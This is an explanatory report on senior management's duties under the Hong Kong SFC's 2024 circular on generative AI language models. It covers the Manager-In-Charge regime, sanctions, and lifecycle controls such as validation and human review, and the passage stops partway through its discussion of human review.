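# Senior management responsibility for generative AI under the Hong Kong SFC's 2024 circular

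## What the circular requires of senior management

The Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) licenses and supervises firms in Hong Kong's securities and futures markets. Its *Licensing Handbook* explains that anyone who carries on a "regulated activity" in those markets, such as dealing in securities or managing assets, needs a licence or registration unless an exemption applies. Companies with such a licence are called licensed corporations, and they include brokers, asset managers, hedge funds and private equity firms. According to the SFC's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025), the regulator admits only those it considers "fit and proper", and much of its leverage over how firms use AI comes from that test.

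On 12 November 2024 the SFC issued a circular to licensed corporations on generative AI language models, which produce text in response to a user's input. The circular took effect immediately (text reprinted in ComplianceDirect, 2024). The first of its four core principles makes a firm's senior management responsible for how the firm governs these models from design to withdrawal.

The SFC had already asked a cross-section of local and international firms how they were using the technology. Firms were using it to answer client enquiries through public chatbots, summarise information, write research reports, identify investment signals and generate computer code. The SFC supports such uses where firms are responsible about them, but it was worried by how little skill it takes to use the models. Because a language model takes instructions in ordinary language, a firm with no background in AI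 can start using one before anyone has built controls around it, and users are tempted to accept its human-sounding answers without checking them. These problems involve staffing and control as much as technology, which may be why the SFC put senior management first.

The SFC told firms to review their policies critically and comply in full. It accepted that some would need time and promised "a pragmatic approach" to judging compliance, but set no end date for this. Davis Polk's *Hong Kong SFC calls for enhanced cybersecurity measures to combat AI-enabled cyberattacks* reports that in June 2026 the SFC repeated the 2024 circular's message on firms' own use of AI in a new circular on cybersecurity. A firm that had not updated its policies by then would have had a weak claim to more time.

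### Legal standing

A circular is a notice from the regulator to the firms it supervises, not legislation. The SFC issues two kinds of formal guidance under the governing statute, the Securities and Futures Ordinance. Section 169 lets it publish codes of conduct for licensed firms, and section 399 lets it issue codes and guidelines more generally. The SFC's *Codes and guidelines* (2023) states that those issued under section 399 are not subsidiary legislation, and that failing to follow them does not by itself expose anyone to legal proceedings.

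The SFC's *Code of Conduct* (2024), the main code for licensed firms, also lacks the force of law, but a court must take any relevant provision into account in proceedings under the Ordinance. The SFC must also consider whether a breach reflects badly on a person's fitness to hold a licence. The Ordinance lets the SFC treat conduct as misconduct if, in its opinion, the conduct is likely to harm the investing public. According to a Legislative Council paper on these powers, the SFC may form that opinion only after it has had regard to its published codes and guidelines. A firm or an individual can therefore lose a licence for breaching the Code, even though a breach is not in itself an offence.

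The 2024 circular ranks below the Code. The SFC's account of the year, *Leading financial market transformation through technology and ESG* (2025), describes the circular's contents as both "regulatory expectations" and "requirements", and the circular itself uses the two words side by side. *SFC's Circular to licensed corporations* (2024), by the law firm Clifford Chance, describes it as guidance on how firms can meet existing obligations. That seems the better reading, because the circular's first principle draws heavily on the Code. Its opening sentence says that a firm should have the resources and procedures its business needs, and comes almost word for word from the Code's General Principle 3. General Principle 9 already gives senior management "primary responsibility" for standards of conduct and proper procedures, and paragraph 14.1 already obliges managers to understand the business,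 its internal controls and the risks it takes on. The SFC would therefore probably discipline a firm for breaching the Code, and use the circular to show what the Code requires of a firm that runs a language model.

It is less certain how much weight a tribunal would give the circular on its own. In a 2009 case described by the Hong Kong law firm Timothy Loh, the Securities and Futures Appeals Tribunal upheld the SFC's disciplinary action but dismissed the FAQs on the SFC's website as a guide to the law. A circular is more formal than FAQs, so the case settles little, but it shows that tribunals need not adopt the regulator's interpretation. The industry has also resisted attempts to give guidance more force. When the SFC proposed changes to section 213 of the Ordinance, under which it can seek court orders, respondents objected that its codes are broad and that section 399(6) rules out any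 right of action for breaching them. Gibson Dunn's *Hong Kong SFC Places Key Reforms to SFO Enforcement Provisions on Hold* (2023) recounts that the SFC disagreed that its proposal would change the status of the codes, but shelved the reforms.

On 28 October 2024 the Financial Services and the Treasury Bureau (FSTB), the government department in charge of financial policy, set out a "dual-track" approach of promoting AI in finance while dealing with its risks. Its *Policy Statement on Responsible Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Market* called on financial institutions to adopt an AI governance strategy, match their safeguards to the risk, and keep people overseeing the systems. It also said the SFC would issue a circular by November to remind firms of the existing rules, and the circular appeared two weeks later. The law firm Freshfields regards the financial regulators'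 AI rules as giving effect to the policy statement.

The general duties in the circular are old, and several date from long before language models, so "remind" is partly right. But it understates the result, because the detail is new. Nothing in the Code's general principles requires a broker to test whether a model changes its answer when a client rephrases a question, or to staff its risk function with people who understand data science. Debevoise's *Helpful Guidance on Managing (Non-Cybersecurity) AI Risks from Hong Kong’s SFC* (2024) describes "new requirements" and expects some firms to need much larger compliance budgets to meet them.

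### Scope, risk and the four principles

The circular applies to licensed corporations that offer "services or functionality" from AI language models, or from third-party products that contain them, in relation to their regulated activities. Linklaters' *Key implications of Hong Kong’s new SFC circular on GenAI Language Models* gives dealing in securities or futures and providing automated trading services as examples of such activities. The same rules apply whether the firm built the model itself, got it from another company in its group or an outside vendor, or uses an open-source model.

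The word "offering" leaves some doubt about whether the circular covers tools that only a firm's staff use. A&O Shearman's *Hong Kong SFC issues circular on the use of generative AI* interprets the circular as covering firms that merely use third-party products in their regulated activities. That is the safer reading, since the SFC's list of uses includes several that no client would use directly, such as finding investment signals.

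A firm may apply all of these requirements, including the first principle, in proportion to risk. Risk depends on the potential impact of a particular use and how likely it is to go wrong, so the same model may need light controls in one department and heavy ones in another. The SFC still holds firms accountable for their output, whatever safeguards they adopt.

The SFC generally considers a use high-risk when a firm employs a language model to provide investment recommendations, advice or research to investors or clients, because a faulty output could lead the firm to recommend an unsuitable product or could mislead an investor who is making a decision. These uses need extra safeguards, including having a person check the output before it reaches the user. The SFC also reminds firms of their duty to notify it of significant changes in their business.

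Whether a use is high-risk depends on what the output is for and who receives it. Drafting research for clients is high-risk, while helping a programmer write code appears not to be. A chatbot could be either, depending on whether it only handles account queries or starts to discuss which fund to buy. Summaries are also hard to classify. An internal digest of company announcements becomes high-risk if an adviser passes it on to a client as research, even though the model has not changed.

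The four core principles divide the work as follows:

1. Senior management should see to it that the firm has effective policies, controls and qualified oversight throughout a model's life.
2. The firm should manage the risk of the model itself by validating it, testing it from user input to final output, and monitoring it in use.
3. The firm should protect its models and data against cyberattack and leakage, and look after the quality of any data it uses for training.
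4. The firm should choose and monitor outside providers with care, and plan for the day when a provider's service fails.

The last three principles describe work that specialists do. The first decides who must make sure that it happens.

### The duties under the first principle

Senior management should ensure that the firm has implemented effective policies, procedures and internal controls for each language model. The circular does not prescribe a specific document, so a firm could presumably extend its existing policies on technology and model risk rather than write a separate one for AI. A policy that staff have never put into practice is not "implemented", and the word "effective" gives the SFC grounds to look at results. The duty builds on paragraph 4.3 of the SFC's Code, under which firms should already have internal controls that can protect them and their clients from loss through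 fraud and professional misconduct.

As well as controls, the circular requires adequate senior management oversight and governance "by suitably qualified and experienced individuals". This phrase can be read in two ways. Freshfields takes it as a duty to have qualified people oversee the development of in-house models and the procurement of external ones, which a senior manager could meet by hiring well. But the requirement is for *senior management* oversight by such individuals, which suggests that the managers who oversee the models need relevant knowledge themselves. The circular does not specify which managers these are. Firms must identify them using the SFC's Manager-In-Charge regime, under which they tell the SFC who is principally responsible for each core function. A firm that gives work such as validation to a group company remains responsible for its own compliance.

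Both duties apply throughout the model lifecycle, which the SFC divides into model development and model management. Model development consists of design, implementation, customisation, training, testing and calibration. Model management consists of validation, approval, ongoing review and monitoring, use and decommissioning. Validation and approval therefore count as model management, even though they happen before anyone uses the model.

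The division matters because many firms will never build a model. The development requirements apply only to a firm that develops, customises, refines or enhances one, but the SFC sets that threshold low. A firm crosses it by fine-tuning a model (training it further on the firm's own data), adding filters to its output, or using retrieval-augmented generation (connecting it to a store of documents from which it retrieves passages before it answers). A firm stays below the threshold if it uses an off-the-shelf product and adjusts only basic settings such as the temperature, which controls how much the model's wording varies. Such a firm still has every duty of model management. Its senior managers cannot treat the vendor's assurances as approval. Someone at the firm must validate the product for its intended use, approve it, monitor its performance, and eventually retire it.

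A firm's governance framework must also include a way of identifying high-risk use cases, based on the potential harm to clients, particularly if the model's output is inaccurate or inappropriate. The SFC's examples are advice, recommendations and research. Debevoise observes that the list is not exhaustive, so a firm that checks its uses only against those three would miss others that could hurt clients. For instance, a chatbot that misstates the deadline for a rights issue gives no investment advice, but a client who relied on it could lose money. The SFC leaves it to the firm, at least initially, to decide whether that makes the chatbot high-risk.

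Under the circular, senior managers are responsible for the competence of the staff in charge in the business, risk, compliance and technology functions. Those staff should be able to manage the firm's use of language models, which takes "relevant competence" in AI, data science, model risk management and the field in which the firm applies the model. This is the first principle's most demanding addition to the Code, under which firms should already employ fit and proper staff with suitable training or experience (paragraph 4.1). The word "relevant" suggests that each function needs the knowledge its own part requires, and that the team as a whole should cover all four fields. A stricter reading would require a compliance officer to be competent in data science and an engineer to know the rules on suitability. A small asset manager may find even the looser standard hard to meet. Debevoise,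 which recommends training, points out that the circular does not explicitly require it, but most licensed corporations probably could not meet the standard without either training or outside help.

Legal and compliance staff should assess the firm's use of language models for compliance risk, including whether a deployment could undermine the firm's ability to meet its legal and regulatory obligations. The assessment covers more than whether the circular permits the tool. A model that drafts messages to clients might pass every technical test and still produce statements that breach the Code's rule against misleading representations. Because the SFC makes the assessment a governance duty, compliance staff have a reason to get involved before launch, when they can still change the design.

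The remaining duty falls on senior managers personally as well as on the firm. They should be aware of the risks and limitations of the model and of its input data, and should ensure that, given those limitations, the model is fit for purpose and appropriate for the specific use. The SFC describes the main weaknesses they need to know about:

- A model can hallucinate, which means that it gives a plausible answer that is wrong. The SFC includes here the habit of agreeing with the user's opinion whether or not it is correct.
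- Bias can enter through the training data, or through the developer's assumptions and design choices.
- Performance can drift, so that a model which passed its tests at launch no longer does the job it once did.
- Firms depend on a small number of outside providers, and an outage at one of them could stop a service.

Under paragraph 14.1 of the SFC's Code, senior managers should have timely access to all relevant information about the business and seek advice where they need it. This gives a sense of how much they must know about a model. A manager should be able to say what the model gets wrong, how often, and what a client would lose as a result, but need not be able to explain how a neural network works. These facts can justify approving a product for one use and rejecting it for another. An error rate that is tolerable in a first draft for an analyst, who knows the company and will check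 the figures, may be unacceptable in an answer that goes straight to a retail investor.

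## Deciding who answers for AI: the Manager-In-Charge regime

The first principle places its duties on "senior management", so a firm has to know who that includes. The SFC's Code of Conduct gave senior management primary responsibility for a firm's conduct but did not define the term, as Simmons & Simmons noted in *Hong Kong's 'Manager-in-Charge' regime* (2017). The SFC addressed this in a circular of 16 December 2016, which told licensed corporations to name a Manager-In-Charge for each of eight "core functions". A Manager-In-Charge is a person principally responsible for managing the function.

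The SFC's stated aim was clarity, and Ashley Alder, then its chief executive, wanted senior managers to be "well aware of the obligations currently imposed on them" and of their potential liability, according to the press release in Mondo Visione's *New Hong Kong Securities And Futures Commission Measures To Heighten Senior Management* (2016). The United Kingdom had introduced a Senior Managers Regime in March 2016, and Simmons & Simmons' *Hong Kong's Manager in Charge regime* (2018) describes the Hong Kong measure as tracking it. Clifford Chance's *SFC introduces manager-in-charge regime to heighten senior management accountability* (2016) describes Hong Kong's version as much less detailed or prescriptive.

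In its FAQs, *Measures for augmenting senior management accountability in licensed corporations*, the SFC maintains that the regime adds nothing to anyone's liability. This is legally correct, because the SFC could already discipline anyone involved in managing a licensed firm. But in practice, a manager who has acknowledged being in charge of a function will find it harder to claim later that someone else was responsible for it.

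The filing requirements began on 18 April 2017. Existing firms had until 17 July 2017 to submit details of their managers and an organisation chart, and managers who needed the SFC's approval for their roles had to apply by 16 October 2017. Banks that carry on securities business are outside the regime and report their management structure under a parallel scheme run by the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the banking regulator.

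### Core functions and the people who head them

Three of the eight core functions concern running the business: overall management oversight, key business line, and operational control and review. The other five are risk management, compliance, information technology, finance and accounting, and the prevention of money laundering and terrorist financing.

A "key business line" is any business that consists of regulated activity, even if it earns no revenue yet. Together, the managers of these lines must cover every regulated activity the firm carries on. "Operational control and review" means setting up controls over the firm's operations and checking that they work and that staff follow them. The SFC's examples of people who might head this function include a chief operating officer and a head of internal audit. Conventus Law (2017) expected the internal audit example to cause confusion.

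A Manager-In-Charge must have real authority. Charltons' *New SFC Measures to Increase the Accountability of Licensed Corporations’ Senior Management* (2017) lists four signs of it, any one of which may be enough:

- a position that allows the person to exert significant influence on how the firm conducts the function
- authority to make decisions for the function, such as taking business risks within set limits
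- authority to allocate resources or spend money on it
- authority to represent it, for instance in senior management meetings

The SFC also looks at seniority, and generally expects a Manager-In-Charge to report directly to the board or to the manager responsible for overall management oversight, who in many firms is the chief executive. One person may head several functions, and two or more people may share a function. A Manager-In-Charge may live outside Hong Kong, work for another company in the group, or serve several licensed corporations if this creates no conflict of interest.

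Some Managers-In-Charge must also be Responsible Officers, the people whom the SFC approves to supervise regulated activities. A firm needs at least two Responsible Officers for each regulated activity. The SFC generally expects the managers in charge of overall management oversight and key business lines to be Responsible Officers, because they usually supervise regulated activities or take part in them. A chief executive who has spent a career in risk or compliance may still qualify, typically on the condition that they work alongside a fully competent Responsible Officer.

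The heads of the other functions do not need this approval. If they hold no licence, the SFC does not vet them individually, and the firm must make sure they are fit and proper. The SFC may therefore never have examined the industry experience of the person who runs a firm's technology, although it will have examined that of the person who runs its advisory business.

The board must approve the management structure, including each appointment, and make sure every Manager-In-Charge has acknowledged the role. It should also adopt a formal document that sets out the roles, responsibilities and reporting lines of senior management, which the SFC may ask to see. The firm separately files an organisation chart showing its hierarchy and business units, the position of every Manager-In-Charge, and the job titles of the people above and directly below them. A firm has seven business days to tell the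 SFC when it appoints or loses a Manager-In-Charge. The SFC's public register lists Responsible Officers but not Managers-In-Charge, so clients cannot look up who is in charge of a firm's technology or compliance.

### How the 2024 circular connects to the regime

The body of the 2024 circular does not mention Managers-In-Charge or the Code of Conduct, and none of the eight core functions is specific to AI. The Code's duties on senior management connect the circular to Managers-In-Charge. The SFC had already explained that senior management includes a firm's directors, Responsible Officers and Managers-In-Charge. Its FAQs apply General Principle 9 and paragraph 14.1 of the Code to all of them, whether or not they hold a licence. The duties that the 2024 circular gives to "senior management" therefore fall on these people, including non-executive directors.

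This still leaves open which of them should do what. The SFC has been more specific in other areas. Its guidance on regulatory capital calls for a designated Responsible Officer or Manager-In-Charge to oversee the firm's liquid capital calculation and find the root cause of any failure to comply, as Timothy Loh LLP's *Updated SFC Guidance on Management of Regulatory Capital* explains. For AI, the SFC did not ask for a designated person and left the decision to each firm's board.

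The circular narrows the choice of who answers for AI. It requires competent staff in the business, risk, compliance and technology functions, each of which corresponds to a core function under the Manager-In-Charge regime. It also assigns the assessment of compliance risk to the "legal and compliance function". A head of legal is not a Manager-In-Charge unless he or she also runs compliance, so the compliance manager would presumably answer for the assessment even where lawyers carry it out.

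The table gives one workable allocation. The SFC has not prescribed it, and a board could reasonably move several of the duties.

| Core function | AI duties that fit it |
|---|---|
| Overall management oversight | Put the AI policy to the board; make sure all the functions have competent staff; settle disputes over whether to launch or withdraw a model |
| Key business line | Define what the model is for and who receives its output; identify possible harm to clients; provide the people who check high-risk output |
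| Operational control and review | Build the controls into daily work; check that staff follow them |
| Risk management | Decide which uses are high-risk; arrange independent validation; monitor performance |
| Finance and accounting | Answer for any model used in the firm's own accounts and capital calculations |
| Information technology | Build or install the model; secure it and its data; keep a list of outside software; plan for outages |
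| Compliance | Assess legal and regulatory risk; check disclosures to clients; notify the SFC of significant changes in the business |
| Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing | Answer for any model used to screen clients or transactions |

Risk management is responsible for validation because the SFC wants the people who develop a model to be separate from those who validate and approve it, where practicable. The Manager-In-Charge regime allows a small firm to put one person in charge of both technology and risk, but such a firm would do well to have someone else validate any model its own staff have customised.

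### One manager, several managers or a committee

A board could make one senior person the lead for AI. The SFC and the board would then know whom to ask, and a tool that several departments use would be less likely to go unnoticed. But the lead would need authority over those departments. A head of risk who cannot stop the sales team from launching a chatbot can only coordinate other people's decisions. The manager in charge of overall management oversight could stop the launch, but may have little time to study individual models.

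Sharing the duties among existing managers avoids this problem, since each already controls the relevant staff and budget. Each manager is also likely to understand the duties assigned to them. But tasks may be missed if each manager expects another to do them. For example, business staff may assume that risk staff are monitoring a model after launch, while risk staff wait for business staff to report complaints. Where two people head a single core function, the SFC requires the board's formal document to specify each person's responsibilities. The SFC does not expressly extend this rule to AI duties divided among several functions, but the same reasoning applies, and the document is the obvious place to record the division.

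The banking regulator's guidance (HKMA, 2024) expects banks' boards and senior managers to use "an appropriate committee" to consider how generative AI could affect customers, while remaining accountable themselves. A committee suits decisions that need several kinds of knowledge, such as whether a research tool is accurate enough to use with clients, but it cannot be a Manager-In-Charge. The SFC requires even a firm run by a management committee to name an individual, such as the chairperson, for overall management oversight. If a committee approves a model on condition that someone fixes a fault, one manager still has to make sure the fault is fixed.

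Most firms would probably do best to divide the duties among their existing managers and make the one responsible for overall management oversight accountable for any gaps. A large firm with dozens of models may also need a committee. A committee would add little at a broker with a handful of staff, because its members would be the same few people.

The riskiest choice is to leave AI to the technology manager alone, which is tempting because language models are delivered as software. The SFC's chairman warned against this in October 2026, saying that AI cannot be just an IT department project, according to *首份AI应用调查，香港证监会划四大监管重点，AI不能替人背锅* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 证券时报.

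A technology manager can judge whether a system is secure and available, but is rarely the right person to judge whether an investment recommendation suits a retired client. Yet investment advice is the SFC's main example of a high-risk use and a regulated activity that Responsible Officers must supervise. If the technology team also built the model, the manager would be approving the team's own work.

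This choice does not protect the other managers either. According to a second Conventus Law (2017) article, all eight areas covered by the SFC's Internal Control Guidelines, including information management, are relevant to the managers in charge of overall management oversight and key business lines. The head of an advisory business who lets advisers use a language model therefore remains responsible for supervising the advice, even if someone else manages the software.

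### When a group company does the work

Many licensed corporations belong to international groups whose AI teams are outside Hong Kong. These firms can delegate work such as model validation, but they remain responsible for complying with Hong Kong's rules. If the delegated work relates to a high-risk use, the 2024 circular also requires the firm to have sufficient management oversight of the model and to monitor it continuously.

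The Manager-In-Charge regime determines who can provide that oversight. A firm that outsources a core function still needs a Manager-In-Charge for it, and cannot appoint a supplier who holds no position of authority in the firm. An employee who handles day-to-day contact with the supplier qualifies only if they have enough seniority and authority to make decisions and are accountable for the results.

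Suppose a group's London office builds an AI research assistant for analysts in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong firm could appoint the London head of technology as its Manager-In-Charge, provided that person has authority within the firm and is properly accountable to it. Or it could appoint a local manager to oversee what London provides. Clifford Chance predicted in 2016 that the second option could be hard for groups with few senior staff in Hong Kong.

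Under either arrangement, someone must be able to refuse the product or insist on changes. According to Charltons, when other group companies help set a firm's policies, the firm's senior management should check whether those policies suit the Hong Kong business and change them if necessary. For example, a validation report from London might show that a model summarises English company filings well but give no evidence of how it handles the Chinese filings that the Hong Kong analysts read. A local manager without the power to delay the launch could do little about that gap.

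### The June 2026 circular on AI-enabled cyberattacks

The SFC has singled out a particular manager on one AI-related risk, cyberattacks by people who use AI. On 2 June 2026 it issued a circular telling firms to strengthen their defences against such attacks. Reported cyberattacks in Hong Kong had risen 27%, from 12,536 in 2024 to 15,877 in 2025, according to Mondo Visione's *Hong Kong Securities and Futures Commission Urges Licensed Firms To Guard Against* (2026). The SFC was also concerned that AI helps attackers find and exploit weaknesses faster than firms can repair them.

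The SFC expects the Manager-In-Charge of Information Technology to ensure that the firm reviews, approves and promptly implements the necessary changes to its cybersecurity. Law firms differ on how much responsibility this manager bears. Mayer Brown (2026) reads the circular as holding senior management, and the technology manager "in particular", ultimately responsible for cybersecurity risk. Davis Polk reports that senior management as a whole remains ultimately responsible, and describes the technology manager's role as ensuring that the changes happen. The second reading better fits the SFC's press release, in which Eric Yip, its executive director of intermediaries, gave "primary responsibilities" to senior management without mentioning technology managers.

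The circular deals mainly with external attacks, but it also covers the firm's own language models. Firms should include the risks from these models in their cybersecurity framework and incident response plans. Charltons' *New SFC Requirements for Cybersecurity to Counter AI-enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes several controls that apply directly to the models. Firms should limit a tool's permissions and connections to other systems to what its intended use needs, prevent untrusted input from changing a system's instructions, and require a second person to approve high-impact actions.

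The SFC expects fund depositaries, virtual asset trading platforms and firms that offer electronic trading, particularly large retail brokers, to implement every measure in the circular's appendix. Other licensed firms may take account of their size, complexity and exposure. The SFC also plans thematic reviews of how well prepared firms are for cyberattacks.

The technology manager therefore has a clear duty to secure the firm's language models, but that duty does not cover the quality of the models' investment advice. A firm that relied on the June circular to make this manager responsible for AI in general would be applying it well beyond its subject.

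### Sanctions against individuals

The SFC can discipline any "regulated person" who is guilty of misconduct or is not fit and proper. The term covers everyone involved in managing a licensed corporation, whether or not they hold a licence or live in Hong Kong. The SFC can reprimand or fine them, suspend or revoke a licence or an approval as a Responsible Officer, and ban them from applying for either. It can therefore still fine, reprimand or ban a technology manager who has no licence.

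A firm's misconduct also counts as a manager's misconduct if it occurred with the manager's consent or connivance, or because of the manager's neglect. Neglect is the most likely ground in a case about AI, because a manager is more likely to fail to ask whether a chatbot has been tested than to knowingly let it mislead clients.

A manager is not automatically liable for a failure, because the SFC considers the person's actual or apparent authority, level of responsibility, supervisory duties, and control over or knowledge of the failure. A precise allocation of duties can therefore protect a manager or expose one. For example, if the board's document makes risk management responsible for monitoring a model, the head of compliance has a stronger defence when the monitoring fails.

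Criminal liability is more remote. The firm must first be guilty of an offence under the Ordinance, and the manager must have taken part in it, consented to it or been reckless; neglect alone is not enough.

A case involving the credit rating agency Moody's suggests that managers could face discipline over an internal AI tool even if they argue that it is not part of the firm's regulated business. Moody's argued that the Code did not apply to a report it had published on warning signs at emerging-market companies, because the report was not part of its licensed rating business. The Securities and Futures Appeals Tribunal disagreed, finding that the report was itself a credit rating and that, even if it was not, it was closely enough related to Moody's ratings to be covered. An AI tool that summarises company accounts might likewise be covered if advisers rely on the summaries when they recommend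 shares.

The SFC has also punished a firm for failing to supervise someone else's work. In February 2024 it reprimanded an asset manager and fined it HK$2.8 million over a Cayman Islands fund, according to Howse Williams' *Bite the Bullet* (2024). Between May 2018 and May 2020 the firm relied heavily on an investment manager to run the fund and did not supervise that manager's work. The fund held only one to three stocks at the time and was heavily concentrated in stocks it was not allowed to own. The firm also lacked adequate controls to keep the fund within its mandate.

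The SFC also reprimanded the portfolio manager and suspended him for seven months for his involvement in the breaches. The case is therefore weaker evidence of how it would treat a manager whose only fault was inattention. Neither this case nor the one against Moody's concerned AI, but a firm that lets its parent company or a vendor run a language model and never checks the results would be relying on others in much the same way as the asset manager did.

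## Carrying out the duties through a model's life

The SFC sets out what senior managers must achieve but lets them decide how. The table breaks the work into nine steps. Firms must document the results of testing, calibration, validation and ongoing review. Linklaters advises them to document their processes too, even though the SFC has promised a pragmatic approach. The other records in the table are good practice rather than explicit requirements.

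| Step | What management decides | Record | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every use | Which tools staff may try, and who must report a new use | Inventory with an owner and a permitted purpose for each use | Staff use a tool that is missing from the inventory |
| Sort uses by risk | Which uses are high-risk | Rating with written reasons | Clients receive output from a tool rated as internal |
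| Write the policy | What staff may do with each tool, and who can stop it | Approved policy, and proof that staff have read it | Staff paste client data into a public chatbot |
| Check competence | Whether to train, hire or buy in help | Skills needed for each role; training records | Nobody can challenge a validation report |
| Assess compliance | Whether the use is lawful, and whether to notify the SFC | Assessment dated before launch | Compliance staff first hear of a tool from a client's complaint |
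| Validate and approve | Whether the tool is good enough for this use, and on what conditions | Validation report; signed approval | The approval is older than the test results |
| Monitor | What to measure, and what result calls for action | Regular reports, with minutes of what managers did about them | Bad figures arrive and nobody acts |
| Re-approve after changes | Which changes need fresh validation | Log that matches each change to a new test | A vendor updates a model and nobody retests it |
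| Withdraw | When to suspend or retire a tool, and how to work without it | Dated decision; confirmation that access has ended | Staff go on using a tool after its withdrawal |

An invented example shows how the steps fit together. A broker with 60 staff wants a tool that summarises internal meetings, a chatbot that answers clients' questions about their accounts, and a tool that drafts research notes for analysts to check and send to clients.

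### Listing the uses and sorting them by risk

The broker's chatbot and drafting tool need separate entries in the inventory even if they run on the same underlying model, because risk depends on the use. A list of software licences is therefore not enough. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which reviewed banks' use of AI in 2024, considers it good practice for an inventory to record the authorised scope of each use, according to IQ-EQ's *Use of generative AI language models by financial institutions* (2025). Ocorian's *Generative AI* (2025) also recommends an inventory as part of managing outside providers.

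The hardest uses of generative AI to find are those that do not appear in purchase records, such as a free chatbot that an analyst opens in a browser, or a summarising feature that a vendor adds to software the firm already has. Managers have to ask staff about these, and staff are more likely to answer honestly if admitting they use a tool does not get them into trouble.

The drafting tool is high-risk because it produces research for clients, but the chatbot probably is not, as long as it sticks to account queries. The summariser carries the least risk. IQ-EQ considers that administrative uses, such as extracting information, pose no material threat to a firm's operations. It still recommends checking the vendor's terms before deployment and whenever they change, because a vendor may train its models on what users type in. This check matters more than any test of summary quality for a tool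 that records meetings about unpublished deals.

Because internal summaries can still influence what clients receive, the technology site DigiconAsia suggests that firms in doubt should be ready to apply the stricter safeguards to all uses. That would be expensive for a 60-person broker. Such a firm would do better to bar staff from sending summaries to clients, and to rate the tool again if anyone wants to lift the ban.

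### Writing the policy and checking competence

The policy turns each rating into instructions. For every tool, it should state the permitted purpose, the data staff must not enter into it, who checks the output and who can switch it off. 证券时报 reported that in November 2026 the SFC called for much the same, including clear objectives, defined limits on data access and authorised actions, and effective monitoring and intervention. Srinivasan (2026) reports in *SFC to issue new guidance for agentic AI on rising tech adoption* that the SFC plans principles-based guidance on AI agents, so the broker should expect to revise its policy.

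Clifford Chance treats the circular's competence standard as part of the requirement that staff be fit and proper. On that reading, a firm whose staff do not understand its models has a licensing problem as well as a weak AI policy.

Senior managers are unlikely to know more about a model than the people who use it every day, as DigiconAsia observes, so they depend on those people to spot and report problems. Managers therefore need to check those people's competence rather than infer it from job titles. For the drafting tool, the broker needs an analyst who would notice a wrong earnings figure, a risk officer who can tell a good validation report from a bad one, a compliance officer who knows the rules on research, and someone in technology who understands where the tool gets its documents. One easy check is to give each of them a faulty example and see whether they find the fault.

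The SFC's chairman said in October 2026 that staff do not all need to be AI experts, but they should be able to question a model's output and know when not to rely on it alone.

Firms already keep part of the record under existing training rules. According to the SFC's *Ongoing obligations* page, licensed individuals must complete ten hours of continuous professional training each calendar year, including five on topics directly relevant to their regulated activities. Responsible Officers need two more hours, on regulatory compliance. Firms plan the programme and keep the records for at least three years. A course on checking AI-drafted research could presumably count towards an analyst's hours, because the topics must be relevant to the person's work. But the people who install or validate a model may hold no licence, in which case these rules would not cover them and the broker would have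 to plan and record their training separately.

### Compliance assessment and notice to the SFC

Compliance staff should assess each use before the firm commits to a vendor. For the chatbot, their job includes making sure clients see the required prominent notice that they are dealing with AI and that its answers may be inaccurate. If the chatbot were high-risk, the notice would have to appear every time a client used it.

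A high-risk use may also require notice to the SFC. The Securities and Futures (Licensing and Registration) (Information) Rules require firms to tell the SFC about significant changes in their business or the range of services they offer. The SFC issued a separate reminder of this duty, the *Circular to intermediaries on compliance with notification requirements*. A firm has seven business days to report the change through WINGS-LIC, the SFC's online system.

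The duty to notify the SFC depends on a significant change in the business, so a high-risk use does not automatically trigger it. If the broker already publishes research, a tool that helps analysts write the same notes arguably doesn't change the service. A chatbot that began to recommend funds would be a new type of service. It might also count as robo-advice (automated financial advice), which firms must report to the SFC in any case. In a borderline case, the compliance officer should either record the reasons for not notifying or ask the SFC.

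The SFC also encourages firms to discuss high-risk plans with it as early as possible, preferably while they are planning and developing the service. Some law firms combine this with the duty to notify. Loh (2024), in *SFC Regulation of Generative AI Language Models in Hong Kong Securities Markets*, writes that firms must notify the SFC of significant changes "especially during the development phase", and Linklaters lists early discussion among the requirements. Debevoise and Clifford Chance describe it as encouragement, which fits better with a notification deadline counted from the date of the change. Still, a firm that waits for the deadline may learn of the SFC's objections only after it has paid for the tool and clients have started using it.

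### Validation and approval

A firm must validate a model before approving it. The manager who signs the approval does not need to follow every test, but should get answers to four questions:

- Did the tests use the firm's own kind of material, and run from the user's request to the final output?
- How often was the output materially wrong, and what would those errors have cost a client?
- Did the answers change when testers reworded the same request?
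- Did the controls on security and data work?

A larger test also gives a more precise estimate of the error rate. Suppose the broker tries the drafting tool on 200 notes and finds material errors in ten, or 5%. The true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 9%. If the broker instead found a material error in one of 20 notes, the observed rate would still be 5%, but the plausible range would be from about 1% to more than 20%, which is too wide to support an approval.

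The SFC's rule is that firms that develop models should, where practicable, separate the developers from the people who validate and monitor the models. The rule applies only to firms that develop models, but it can apply to the broker even for tools it bought. If the broker's technology team connects the drafting tool to a store of past research, the SFC counts that as development.

Some commentators state the rule more strictly than the SFC does. Ocorian says a firm must maintain separation, and omits the SFC's qualifier "where practicable". DigiconAsia expects validators to have had no part in design, implementation or testing, and to have no conflicting interests. A firm of 60 may struggle to meet that standard, but it should try to for a research tool. A risk officer and an analyst from outside the project could validate the tool, or the broker could pay an outside specialist. The head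 of research, who wants the tool, should not be the only person to approve it. If the broker decides separation is not practicable, it should record why and what it did instead.

When a vendor reveals little about how it built and tested a model, the SFC expects the firm to assess, as far as practicable, whether the vendor manages model risk effectively. The firm must also assess whether the model performs well enough for the intended use. It can always test performance itself by running the model on its own documents and checking the output. Approval depends more on this test when the vendor reveals less.

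The broker should also ask for the vendor's test results, a history of past failures and notice of future changes. A refusal may be reason enough to reject a high-risk tool. The SFC tells firms to be particularly careful with products marketed as free of hallucination, because these have their own limitations. Linklaters suggests seeking an indemnity where the risk of legal breaches is high. An indemnity may reimburse the broker, but the broker remains responsible for what it sent to clients. With an open-source model there may be no vendor to question, so the firm has to rely on its own controls.

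The approval should state its limits. The broker's approval might allow analysts to produce up to 400 drafts a month, provided one of two named reviewers checks each draft before it goes out.

### Human review and monitoring

For high-risk uses, the SFC requires a human in the loop to check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user. A&O Shearman considers this impractical for activities such as monitoring staff communications, and notes that firms can deal with the requirement case by case. The broker would struggle to argue that checking a few hundred research notes a month is impractical.

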